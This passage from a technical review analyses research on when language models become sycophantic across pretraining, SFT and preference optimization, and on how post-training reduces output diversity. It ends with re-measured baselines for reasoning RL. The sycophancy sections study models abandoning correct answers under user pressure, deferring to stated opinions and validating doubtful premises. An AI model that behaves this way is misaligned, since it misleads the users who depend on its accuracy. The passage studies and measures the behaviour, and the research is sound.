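They conclude that tuning largely creates the susceptibility. In the OLMo 2 lineage, most of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% to 57.7%.

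Yao and colleagues also studied four of these five families. They suggest that the two results are compatible because flip rates and pushes measure different things. This can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree about flip rates. Yao and colleagues found that the base models flipped more often than the tuned ones.

The cues explain some of the disagreement, because most of the seven don't express anyone's opinion. One is a set of solved examples with wrong labels, and another is a fabricated earlier answer from the assistant. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict from the base models' internal activations which answers the tuned versions would flip. The cue raised the prediction's AUROC by 0.17 when it was a suggested answer, and by an average of 0.03 for the five other cues they tested this way. This suggests that the base models' activations reflect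 an explicit suggestion, which fits the finding that these models defer to one.

The way the answers were read may explain more. Yao and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:", which leads a base model toward a letter. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues used each tuned model's tokenizer for its base, so that the prompts were identical, and describe no such ending. A base model will rarely flip if it favors one letter regardless of the question, or if it rarely starts from a correct answer. Either tendency might account for the 11 flips in Llama, but the OLMo 2 figure of 5.3% is harder to explain this way because it is a share of known answers.

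Qwen2.5 is the exception, with more flips in the base model than in the tuned one. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues say this may be because its developers used tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. This explanation fits the earlier evidence that Qwen's base models are already "SFT-like".

### "Are you sure?"

In Yao and colleagues' second test, the user responds to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without suggesting another answer. The researchers sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by the size of the gap. On MMLU, the Llama and Mistral base models gave up at most 20% of their answers in any fifth, and Qwen2.5's base model exceeded 20% only in its two least firm fifths. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

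This behavior was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, it was most frequent at the SFT checkpoint and DPO reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it became more frequent at every stage. Blank and colleagues also found that DPO lowered this kind of sycophancy in Tülu 3.

When the reply was "I think the answer is X", the tuned models switched to the named option on 61% to 100% of the questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage after the base model. Base models also switched, and Llama's base model changed about half of its answers regardless of how firm they were. The claim that base models resist pressure in conversation therefore holds only for objections that name no alternative.

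Even that claim needs more support than the one about deference. The conversation test used the chat template for every model, so the check without a template doesn't cover it. The base model may have kept its answer by copying the letter from earlier in the text, as base models often copied half a sentence in Chan and colleagues' logic prompts. The comparison omits OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter after the objection.

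Yao and colleagues cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that small base models do give way to a bare challenge, but the models in that paper may have been tuned. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B answered questions in free text, and when the user then expressed doubt, they changed 40.7% and 51.7% of their correct answers to wrong ones. In the paper's tables, "Base" means the model before the researchers intervened on its activations, not a pretrained model. The sample reply, which apologizes and tells the user they were right to question the answer, reads like a chat model's. If both models were tuned, the figures agree with what Yao and colleagues found for tuned models and are not evidence about base models.

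### Three benchmarks at every stage

Yang and colleagues tested every released stage of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 on three benchmarks. The first, SycEval, tests how models respond to rebuttals. The second is Anthropic's 2022 set of opinion questions, on which a score of 50% is neutral. The third, ELEPHANT, scores open-ended advice for social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

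| Score (%) | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
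| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

They argue that preference optimization plays a secondary role, because every SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the score measured after the preference stage. This ratio understates the effect of the preference stage because it includes the score the base model had before tuning. On the opinion questions, the Llama base already had 78% of Tülu 3's score after DPO. SFT contributed 12.7 of the 19.9 points between those two checkpoints, and DPO contributed the other 7.2, a smaller share but still more than a third of the rise.

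The ELEPHANT average also leaves out the measure that DPO raised most, which is how often models avoid giving direct guidance to people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. DPO raised this rate from 65.8% to 83.9% in Olmo 3 and from 67.2% to 82.8% in Tülu 3. But the average also omits how often models accept the user's framing on the same posts, which DPO lowered from 87.7% to 70.5% in Olmo 3.

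ELEPHANT's base scores depend heavily on how the researchers treated incoherent text. For Olmo 3's base model, they kept 15% to 36% of the responses on each dataset. Discarding the rest raised the base score from 36.9 to 52.9 and reduced the apparent effect of SFT from 47 points to 31.

### Why base models gave way most often in SycEval

In all three lineages, the base model had the highest SycEval score. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly stand by their answers in conversation. Both studies tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so at least for that model, the discrepancy must come from differences between the tests.

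One difference is that every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer instead of only objecting. The mildest version just asserts that answer, and the others add a claim of expertise, an invented explanation or an invented citation. The rebuttals get stronger, but each is in a separate conversation, so pressure doesn't build up. Half of them come before the question, as a note stating the wrong answer, so they are claims in the prompt rather than replies to the model. Llama's base model changed about half of its answers when Yao and colleagues' follow-up named an option, which isn't far from the 59.0% in SycEval. Naming an answer therefore explains much of the base model's high score. It doesn't explain why the tuned models scored lower, since they gave way more often than their base models in most of Yao and colleagues' conversations.

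The subject of the questions explains some of that. SycEval combines grade-school math with medical questions, and the two give different results:

| Correct answers given up (%) | Base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, SmolLM3 | 65.6 | 37.0 | 25.2 |
| Math, Olmo 3 | 76.8 | 46.9 | 60.6 |
| Math, Tülu 3 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 24.6 |
| Medicine, SmolLM3 | 66.1 | 86.0 | 80.2 |
| Medicine, Olmo 3 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 81.6 |
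| Medicine, Tülu 3 | 61.2 | 79.6 | 71.9 |

Math was the only subject on which the base models clearly gave way more often than their tuned versions. On medicine, SFT raised the rate by about 20 points in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and barely changed it in Olmo 3. The subjects likely differ because a tuned model can rework a math problem after a rebuttal but has no comparable way to recheck a medical fact.

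Combining the subjects also changes the result for Tülu 3. The test counts only questions that a model first answers correctly, and the tuned models answered more of the math questions correctly. The published rates imply that math accounted for about a third of the rebuttals given to the Llama base model but 55% of those given to Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. With the base model's mix of subjects, the SFT checkpoint would have scored about 62%, above the base model's 59.0%.

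The prompt format probably raised the base models' scores further. Tuned models received the rebuttal as an ordinary chat message, while base models received a plain transcript in which the user's line came before the label "Revised Answer:". The natural continuation of that label is an answer that differs from the first. Yao and colleagues' format may have had the opposite bias, if it encouraged base models to repeat a letter.

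The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, checked only whether the second free-text answer was right, so a base model's new arithmetic mistake counted as sycophancy even if it had nothing to do with the user's suggestion. SycEval has no neutral follow-up message, which would have shown how often answers change without any pressure. Measuring letter probabilities avoids these arithmetic mistakes but leaves out everything a model would go on to write.

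Filtering is a weaker explanation here than it is for ELEPHANT. Yang and colleagues cut a response off where it started a new question and never counted an off-topic second answer as giving way. If either step changed the base models' rates, it should have lowered them, unless the cut removed a correct answer that came later.

Nobody has yet tested the Llama base model with a bare objection in Yang and colleagues' transcript format. Until someone does, the two studies support narrower claims than their abstracts make: base models mostly withstand a bare objection in a chat template, and they readily abandon math answers when a transcript supplies a wrong answer and asks for a revision.

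### Sycophancy during pretraining

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, solve some of these problems by writing the model's first answer themselves and subtracting a neutral control. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. In one item, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The transcript then has the assistant call this either wrong or acceptable, and the researchers run both versions. Next, the user states the opposite opinion, asks "Are you sure?" or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. The score for stated opinions is

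$$S = P(\text{change}\mid\text{opposing opinion}) - P(\text{change}\mid\text{neutral remark})$$

averaged over the two planted verdicts. The control turned out to be essential. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage, the model's probability of changing the verdict was 0.46 even after the neutral remark.

In most lineages, models gave way before post-training began, but the behavior appeared at different times. K2-Horizon 3.7B, another open model, already gave way at its first published checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, *S* stayed low through pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with SFT. In Olmo 3 7B, *S* jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix, and the model gave way to bare challenges more often soon after. Other data arrived at the same time, so the timing doesn't prove that the instruction data caused the change.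 It is still the best evidence so far that a comparison starting from Olmo 3 Base misses much of the change.

Post-training then raised *S* in some of the 29 lineages and lowered it in others, by a median of 0.11. Olmo 3's Instruct version was less sycophantic than the base model, while its Think version was more sycophantic.

These results don't directly contradict Yao and colleagues' claim about bare objections, because the experiments differ. Yao and colleagues used only correct answers that the model had chosen itself. Huang and Cai planted two verdicts, one of which usually goes against the model's own preference. The gap for that verdict is negative from the start, so a small push is enough to reverse it. Huang and Cai also used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because early checkpoints failed a comprehension test in the chat template.

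Two models with similar averages can yield to pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai used related models to predict which items would move a released model most, beyond what its behavior without pressure already suggested. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement. For six models tuned with SFT and DPO, the model's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98 when the pressure was a stated opinion. The base scored at most 0.15, and models tuned differently from the same base scored at most 0.44. On the peanut item, the opposing opinion raised one Llama-based model's probability of changing its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, but another's only from 0.49 to 0.60. So the general tendency to yield often predates post-training, but post-training largely determines which questions it affects. The second finding, about which questions are affected, comes from 240 moral questions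 and a smaller check on factual claims.

### Does preference optimization amplify sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference optimization should make sycophancy worse. They start from the ideal solution described in the section on temperature, in which training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(*r*/β). For a prompt containing a false belief, let *q* be the share of responses that agree with the user before preference optimization. Let *w*₁ be the average multiplier for agreeing responses and *w*₀ the average for the others. Afterward, the share is

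$$q' = \frac{q\,w_1}{q\,w_1 + (1-q)\,w_0} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{w_1}{w_0}$$

Agreement rises exactly when *w*₁ is greater than *w*₀. If *w*₁/*w*₀ is 2, a model that agreed 50% of the time will agree 67% of the time, while a rate of 92% will rise to 96% and a rate of 1% to only 2%. Preference optimization can therefore amplify existing agreement, but it has little effect on a model that almost never agrees.

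Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace a high ratio to the people who compare responses. If those people favor agreement over accuracy, the reward model learns to do the same. Shapira et al. propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses, just large enough to stop agreement from rising.

Whether training increases or decreases sycophancy can also depend on how strongly it optimizes the reward. Suppose that every response that corrects the user gets a reward of 0.5, while responses that agree get 0 nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise. Agreeing responses average only 0.4, so weak optimization slightly reduces agreement. Under stronger optimization, at β = 1, the average multipliers are 6.4 for agreeing responses and 1.6 for correcting ones, so a few very highly rated agreeing responses are enough to increase agreement sharply.

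The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that RLHF always amplifies sycophancy, as the paper's title suggests. The same formula predicts a decrease whenever the reward favors correction. Yang and colleagues' figures include both increases and decreases, even for the same preference stage in Tülu 3. On the opinion questions, the preference stage doubled Tülu 3's odds of agreeing, multiplied Olmo 3's by 1.15 and left SmolLM3's unchanged. On SycEval, it multiplied the odds of giving way by about 0.8 in both Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. These are only rough averages, because the formula applies to each prompt separately.

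A more direct test is to examine the preference data. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic from other answers to opinion questions, and scored the training data along it. The chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones in all three lineages. This fits the opinion results, where the preference stage never lowered agreement, but not the SycEval results. The direction also seems to pick up something besides sycophancy, since the highest-scoring SFT data for Tülu 3 were math problems. This equally weakens the evidence from the preference data and Yang and colleagues' argument that SFT is the main source of sycophancy because it contains 7 to 43 times as many examples with similar scores.

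Even if sycophancy first appears during SFT, it could still come from human preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data for these models came from larger models that had already been through preference optimization. A student trained on the larger models' responses could pick up the effects of preference training without undergoing any itself, and the student's checkpoints alone can't reveal this.

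The theory doesn't readily explain Olmo 3's largest increase on the opinion questions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, which came during the final reinforcement learning stage, after DPO. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia treat a bias toward agreement in a verifiable reward as a faulty specification, since a program that checks answers would not otherwise favor the user's opinion. Either the rewards in that stage favored agreement, or training on other tasks changed how the model responds to opinions.

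## Diversity measured at every stage and among good answers only

Testing a model after every training stage, as the sycophancy studies did, can also show when its responses become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which form three lineages with the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lineages went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

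The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, from math problems and news summaries to stories and contested topics. They deleted the written reasoning before scoring, so the results describe only the final answers. The table shows how much the average distance in meaning changed at each stage, in percent of the base model's value:

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
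|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full lineages end up with almost equally low diversity. Someone who tested only Think would attribute nearly all of the loss to SFT, while someone who tested only Instruct would also attribute some of it to DPO. Results on single tasks vary much more than these averages. On GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

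On most tasks the RL-Zero models had hardly changed from the base model, so they would be expected to keep its diversity. Their 93% therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, and a judge model did not favor their stories over the base model's or the reverse.

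The clearest exception is an RL-Zero model that trained for longer on code. On HumanEval, its share of working programs rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, while the distance between its responses stayed about the same (0.411 in the base model and 0.439 after training). But its working programs were very similar to one another, with a distance of 0.071, compared with 0.091 for Instruct's.

### Training data as a rival explanation

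Think and Instruct went through the same three methods but lost their diversity at different stages, so Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the difference. Think's 2.3 million SFT examples were generated by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's 2.2 million came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. A student model that imitates two similar teachers well will produce text much like theirs, however many examples it is trained on.

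The comparison has a complication, which the researchers acknowledge. SFT for Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the loss of 38% compares Instruct's SFT checkpoint with a model from which that stage did not start. In the order of training, the figures look quite different:

| Checkpoint | Trained from | Diversity (% of base) |
|---|---|---|
| Think, SFT | Base | 38 |
| Instruct, SFT | Think, SFT | 62 |
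| Instruct, DPO | Instruct, SFT | 39 |
| Instruct, final | Instruct, DPO | 34 |

So Instruct's SFT raised diversity by 24 points. SFT had lowered diversity in the previous run, which means it doesn't always make a model less varied. The difference could come from the data or from the starting points, since the two runs differed in both. Separating these explanations would require training the base model directly on Instruct's data.

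DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity Think had left after SFT (4 points of 38) and more than a third of what Instruct had left (23 of 62). Karouzos and colleagues say that DPO removed little from Think because SFT had left little to remove, but that alone doesn't explain why the proportions differ. A floor below which diversity hardly falls could explain the difference. So could the preference data, since Instruct's pairs included conversations of several turns and pairs judged by a GPT model. The group's controlled runs on summaries, described earlier, give some support to the data explanation, because both the data and the objective had large effects in those runs.

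### Wording, meaning and contradiction

All of these percentages use one measure, the distance between embeddings. The study also scored wording, by counting the different word sequences in the 16 responses and dividing by the number that random text of the same length would contain:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

*T* is the total number of sequences, *U* is the number of distinct ones, and *V* is the vocabulary size. The final score is the average of this value over sequence lengths of one to five tokens.

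Another score uses a classifier that judges whether one response implies or contradicts another. The score is 0 if all the responses imply one another, 1 if they are unrelated or if agreement and contradiction cancel out, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh agreement.

The Vendi score estimates how many really different responses there are among the 16. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between responses, divided by 16, the score is

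$$\text{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

If the sixteen responses consist of two unrelated groups of eight identical responses, two eigenvalues are ½ and the rest are zero, which gives a score of 2. Averaged over the tasks, the score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final models. The score uses the same embeddings as the average distance, so it doesn't independently confirm the loss.

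The scores for wording, meaning and contradiction often disagree:

| | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, wording | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Stories, meaning | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stories, contradiction | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| TruthfulQA, wording | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA, meaning | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA, contradiction | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K, wording | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
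| GSM8K, meaning | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GSM8K, contradiction | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

On stories, diversity of wording and diversity of meaning moved in opposite directions in both Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, all three scores fell. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Think's answers became much closer in meaning but contradicted one another slightly more often. Karouzos and colleagues found similar contradictions in Think's answers on contested topics and couldn't tell whether they reflected a range of opinions or incoherence.

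They interpret the story result as tuned models expressing the same content in varied language. That is probably part of the explanation, but the base model's very low wording score also needs explaining. The count pools all 16 responses, so a phrase repeated twenty times adds one to *U* and twenty to *T*. Base models tend to fall into repetitive loops when the sampling favors likely text. Raising the base model's temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased its wording score on stories from 0.23 to 0.36, which fits this explanation. Some of the apparent gain in vocabulary may therefore occur only because the tuned models avoid loops.

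### The base model at its recommended temperature

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6. To check whether this affected the result, they resampled the base model at the recommended 1.0, and its average distance rose from 0.323 to 0.368. The final Think model averages about 0.117, which is 36% of the base model's distance at 0.6 and 32% of its distance at 1.0, so the loss of diversity is slightly larger when the base model uses its recommended temperature. The 38% given above differs from the 36% here because it averages each task's percentage.

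The check also lowered top-p from 0.95 to 0.7, which worked against the higher temperature, and diversity fell on one set of news summaries. The effect of temperature alone is probably larger than the measured effect.

The researchers also resampled only the base model. If tuning has already sharpened a model's probabilities, a temperature of 0.6 may remove a larger share of its diversity than of the base model's, as in the three-answer example in the section on temperature. If every model were sampled at 1.0, Olmo 3 might keep more than 34% to 38%. A large increase seems unlikely, because higher temperatures added little diversity to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's stories, but nobody has published the figures for Olmo 3.

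### Answers without written reasoning

Think models might give similar answers because they reason first, rather than because of what they learned. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each response with an empty reasoning block, so that the model went straight to its answer. They report that this didn't restore diversity in any of the cases they tested, and conclude that the loss is in the weights.

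For 12 of the 15 tasks, their figures support this. The final Think model's average distance on those tasks is 0.118 with reasoning and 0.118 without. The three summarization tasks are different. The win rates here show how often a judge model preferred a model's summary to the reference summary:

| | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, distance | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
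| Reddit posts, win rate (%) | 26.0 | 38.2 | 12.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail, distance | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| CNN/DailyMail, win rate (%) | 47.7 | 97.8 | 49.6 |
| XSum, distance | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| XSum, win rate (%) | 26.7 | 96.0 | 73.9 |

With reasoning suppressed, Think recovered 84% of the lost diversity on Reddit posts, 69% on CNN/DailyMail and 21% on XSum. So the claim that suppressing reasoning never restores diversity is wrong for summaries.

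This extra diversity may not be desirable. On Reddit posts, the summaries were worse than the base model's, so much of the variety may come from summaries that fail in different ways. This explanation fits XSum less well, because diversity nearly doubled there and the summaries still won far more often than the base model's. The researchers also note that an empty reasoning block is unlike anything in the model's training. The distance alone can't distinguish sixteen good summaries from sixteen bad ones, so some researchers build quality into the score.

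### Counting only distinct outputs that work

Random tokens are diverse but useless, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes *effective semantic diversity*, which counts only outputs that are both good enough and different in meaning. The main test used 108 open-ended programming prompts. Each described a function's input, such as a list of numbers, and let the model decide what the function should do with it.

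A program *g* is valid, written *V(g)* = 1, if it runs on every test input without an error and produces some output. Its meaning, *S(g)*, is the list of results it gives on those inputs. Two programs that look nothing alike have the same meaning if their results always match. For *K* programs written for one prompt,

$$\text{Div} = \frac{\bigl|\{S(g_k) : V(g_k)=1\}\bigr|}{K}$$

Suppose a base model writes ten programs. Seven crash, and the other three do three different things, so its score is 3/10, or 0.3. Its tuned version also writes ten programs, and nine run. Three do one thing, two do another, two do a third, and the last two are each unique. That makes five different behaviors and a score of 5/10, or 0.5.

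Among the programs that run, the base model's output has no duplicates, while 5 of the 36 possible pairs in the tuned model's output are duplicates. The tuned model still gives the user more distinct programs that work.

The real results followed this pattern. The researchers drew 32 programs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and from versions tuned by Meta and the Allen Institute. They reported each difference as an effect size, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. From base to tuned models, the distance between embeddings of the programs fell by 1.5 standard deviations, while effective diversity rose by 1.3. From SFT to reinforcement learning, the distance fell by 2.3 and effective diversity rose by 2.5. Among valid programs alone, the models trained with reinforcement learning repeated themselves more than the SFT models. The paper doesn't report this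 comparison for base models.

Validity is a weak test here, because a function that returns its input unchanged would pass. But the test is the same for every model and doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

The paper gives two conflicting definitions of diversity for pairs of programs. In the main text, a working program and a crashing one count as different, but in the appendix they don't. Under the main-text definition, a model that writes five identical working programs and five that crash would score 0.56, even though it has produced only one distinct working program. The results above shouldn't depend on this, since they use either the count of distinct programs or only valid ones, but the appendix definition is the better one for anyone reusing the pair score.

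### The same idea applied to stories

Stories don't run or crash, so for 100 story prompts the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The effective diversity of a pair is the product of the two quality scores and the dissimilarity, all between 0 and 1. In percent, the results for Llama 3.1 8B and its descendants, with no examples in the prompt, were:

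| | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3, final | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |
| Llama Instruct | 37 | 48 | 6.0 |

The final Tülu model has almost two thirds less diversity than its base model when measured by dissimilarity, but nearly twice as much as the base when measured by effective diversity. This reversal depends on the post-training recipe. Meta's Instruct models had lower effective diversity than their Llama 3.1 bases in all six comparisons, which covered two sizes and three prompts. The Instruct models' quality scores are oddly low for released assistants, so the prompts may not have suited them.

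The paper also reports that DPO significantly increased effective diversity over SFT on stories, with an effect size of 0.96, but the paper's raw scores don't show this. Across four Tülu models and three prompts, the score rose in six cases and fell in six, and the average was 16.9 both before and after DPO. The rise from the base models to Tülu's SFT models is much clearer.

### How much of the loss is lost errors?

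On tasks with right and wrong answers, a simpler approach is to compute the usual distance twice, once over all responses and once over the correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues did this for every prompt with at least two correct responses. On GSM8K, the distance between all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Between correct responses it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061. Dividing the second drop by the first gives

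$$\frac{0.135-0.074}{0.172-0.078} = \frac{0.061}{0.094} \approx 0.65$$

Roughly two thirds of the loss therefore remains when only correct solutions count. The other third is variety among wrong answers, which nobody will miss. The same calculation for the other tasks gives very different shares:

| Base → final Instruct | All responses | Correct responses | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
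| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (writing Python) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (writing Python) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text puts the genuine share of the loss on MBPP at 38%, but the share calculated from its scores is about 62%. The genuine and non-genuine shares appear to be swapped in the text.

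The HumanEval figure is hard to interpret because the two models' scores for correct responses come from almost entirely different problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved only 14% at least once, while Instruct solved 98%. If the few problems that the base model can solve are simple ones with an obvious solution, its correct programs will look alike for that reason. A fairer comparison would use only problems that both models solved at least twice. The difference in problems matters less on GSM8K, because both models solved about 95% at least once.

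Karouzos and colleagues argue that diversity among correct answers helps in majority voting, where a model answers many times and the most common answer is used. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think already solved 93% of the problems without voting, so its accuracy could rise by at most 7 points.

Their comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra, Think without reasoning and an RL-Zero model each got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among correct answers and gained 15 points from majority voting, while Think gained 7. But diversity among correct answers doesn't affect the vote, because they all count toward the same result however the model worked them out. Majority voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another, so the larger gain probably comes from the variety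 of the RL-Zero model's errors. If so, variety among wrong answers is also useful to someone who samples many times.

### Variety inside one long answer

An older explanation is that tuned models move variety from separate answers into a single one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests for advice or information. They drew five answers to each. On the controversial questions, they found:

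| | Words per answer | Overlap between answers | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 37 | 0.17 | 2.21 |
| Base, with three examples | 203 | 0.23 | 4.00 |
| Chat | 412 | 0.36 | 4.78 |

Measured by overlap, the share of word stems that two answers have in common, the chat model's answers were far more alike than the base model's. But the base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model tended to present both sides every time, so one chat answer could contain what a user would otherwise have had to collect from several base answers. Lake and colleagues also used GPT-4 to find information in the base model's answers that the chat model had left out. The base answers with the most such information tended to be the least helpful. They concluded that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from filtering out unhelpful content and merging several answers into one.

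The row with examples shows that putting three solved examples in the base model's prompt, without any post-training, produced about a third of the increase in overlap on the controversial questions and more than half on the open-ended ones. A comparison that gives the base model only the question would attribute that part of the increase to post-training.

Length may inflate the overlap too, because long answers share many common words regardless of content. But length can't fully explain the overlap, since GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest overlap (0.45) with answers of only 98 words.

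The explanation suits questions that one answer can cover from several sides. It doesn't work for stories, because a story can't have every possible plot. The purpose of the answers also matters. Someone who asks once is better served by an answer that gives both sides. A researcher who samples a model many times to simulate a population needs some yes answers and some no answers, and a model that always gives both sides is useless for that.

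No one seems to have tested whether Olmo 3 loses diversity because the tuned model merges the content of several answers into one longer answer. Karouzos and colleagues report that length doesn't predict diversity, but they compared average lengths across tasks. To test this explanation, they would have to check whether the tuned model's longer answers to a given prompt contain what the base model spread over several.

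### What a quality filter can hide

Effective diversity can stay level while a model's outputs become both better and much more alike. For stories, the score is roughly quality squared times dissimilarity. If quality rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its square rises by a factor of 2.25, and dissimilarity can fall by 56% without changing the score. Tülu 3 changed in almost exactly this way between SFT and the final model. Its stories got better and their dissimilarity fell from 60 to 25, but effective diversity barely moved.

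*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) reports precision (quality) and recall (coverage) separately, as Verine and colleagues also did in later work. The method turns human and model texts into embeddings and estimates the region that each set occupies. Precision is the share of model texts that fall inside the human region, and recall is the share of human texts that fall inside the model's region. For Llama 2 and Mistral models, chat tuning raised precision and lowered recall. Because recall is measured against human texts, the drop means that the tuned models covered less of what people write, not just that they produced less nonsense.

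Recall has a weakness too, because it may overstate how much human writing a base model covers if the model sometimes writes gibberish. Le Bronnec and colleagues surround each text with a ball that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbor, and they treat all the balls together as the region the texts cover. Widely scattered texts have large balls, so this region can include human writing that the model doesn't cover.

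Which model looks better can also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose that a base model writes a working program only 10% of the time but can produce 60 equally likely kinds, while its tuned version succeeds 90% of the time but can produce only 8 kinds. In 32 attempts, the base model will yield about 3 distinct working programs and the tuned one about 8. In 320 attempts, the base model will yield about 25, and the tuned one still 8. The programming study used 32 attempts throughout, so its reversal might not hold with thousands.

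The results of a quality filter also depend on how quality is defined. Code passes if it runs, but another tuned model judges the stories, and it may give higher scores to the assistant style and lower scores to the unusual writing that tuning removed. Contested questions often have no correct answer to select, and on these Think lost 78% of its base model's diversity of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their scores can't show which views disappeared. That would require reading the answers and classifying the positions they take, as Lake and colleagues did with the categories yes, no and both.

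## Re-measured baselines for reinforcement learning on reasoning

The usual error in claims that post-training adds an ability is measuring the base model badly. Suppose a base model solves 60% of a set of problems, but the grading program can't read a quarter of its correct answers because of their format. The model scores 45%, and training that only fixes the format will seem to add 15 points of ability.

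In spring 2025, several papers reported large gains in math from reinforcement learning that gave the model very little information about which answers were right. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score still rose from 49.4% to 70.8%.

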